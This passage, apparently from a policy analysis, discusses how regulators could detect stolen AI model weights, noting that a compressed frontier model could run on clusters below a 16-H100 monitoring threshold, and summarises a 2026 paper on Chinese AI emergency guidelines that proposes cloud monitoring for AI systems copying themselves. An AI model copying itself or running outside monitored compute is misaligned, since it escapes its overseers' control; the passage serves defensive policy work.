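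These powers depend on what somebody is doing, and usually on where, regardless of how they got the model. This avoids many arguments about theft but could miss a stolen model in use. The draft requires monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and a dozen H100s could hold a compressed copy of a model the size of GPT-4. One copy could therefore run on a cluster the agency does not monitor, and one copy may be enough to look for software flaws.

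Chinese emergency planning covers AI incidents in general. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines issued in September 2025 that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The response has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The paper mentions incidents such as model tampering and cyberattacks carried out with AI. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting access to dangerous models, which works only while the developer controls every copy. They also suggest that cloud companies monitor for AI systems copying themselves, and similar monitoring could help find a stolen model. For the recovery phase, they recommend reviews that look for failures without blaming individuals. Such reviews would encourage a developer's staff to explain how the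 weights got out, even if nobody identified the thief.
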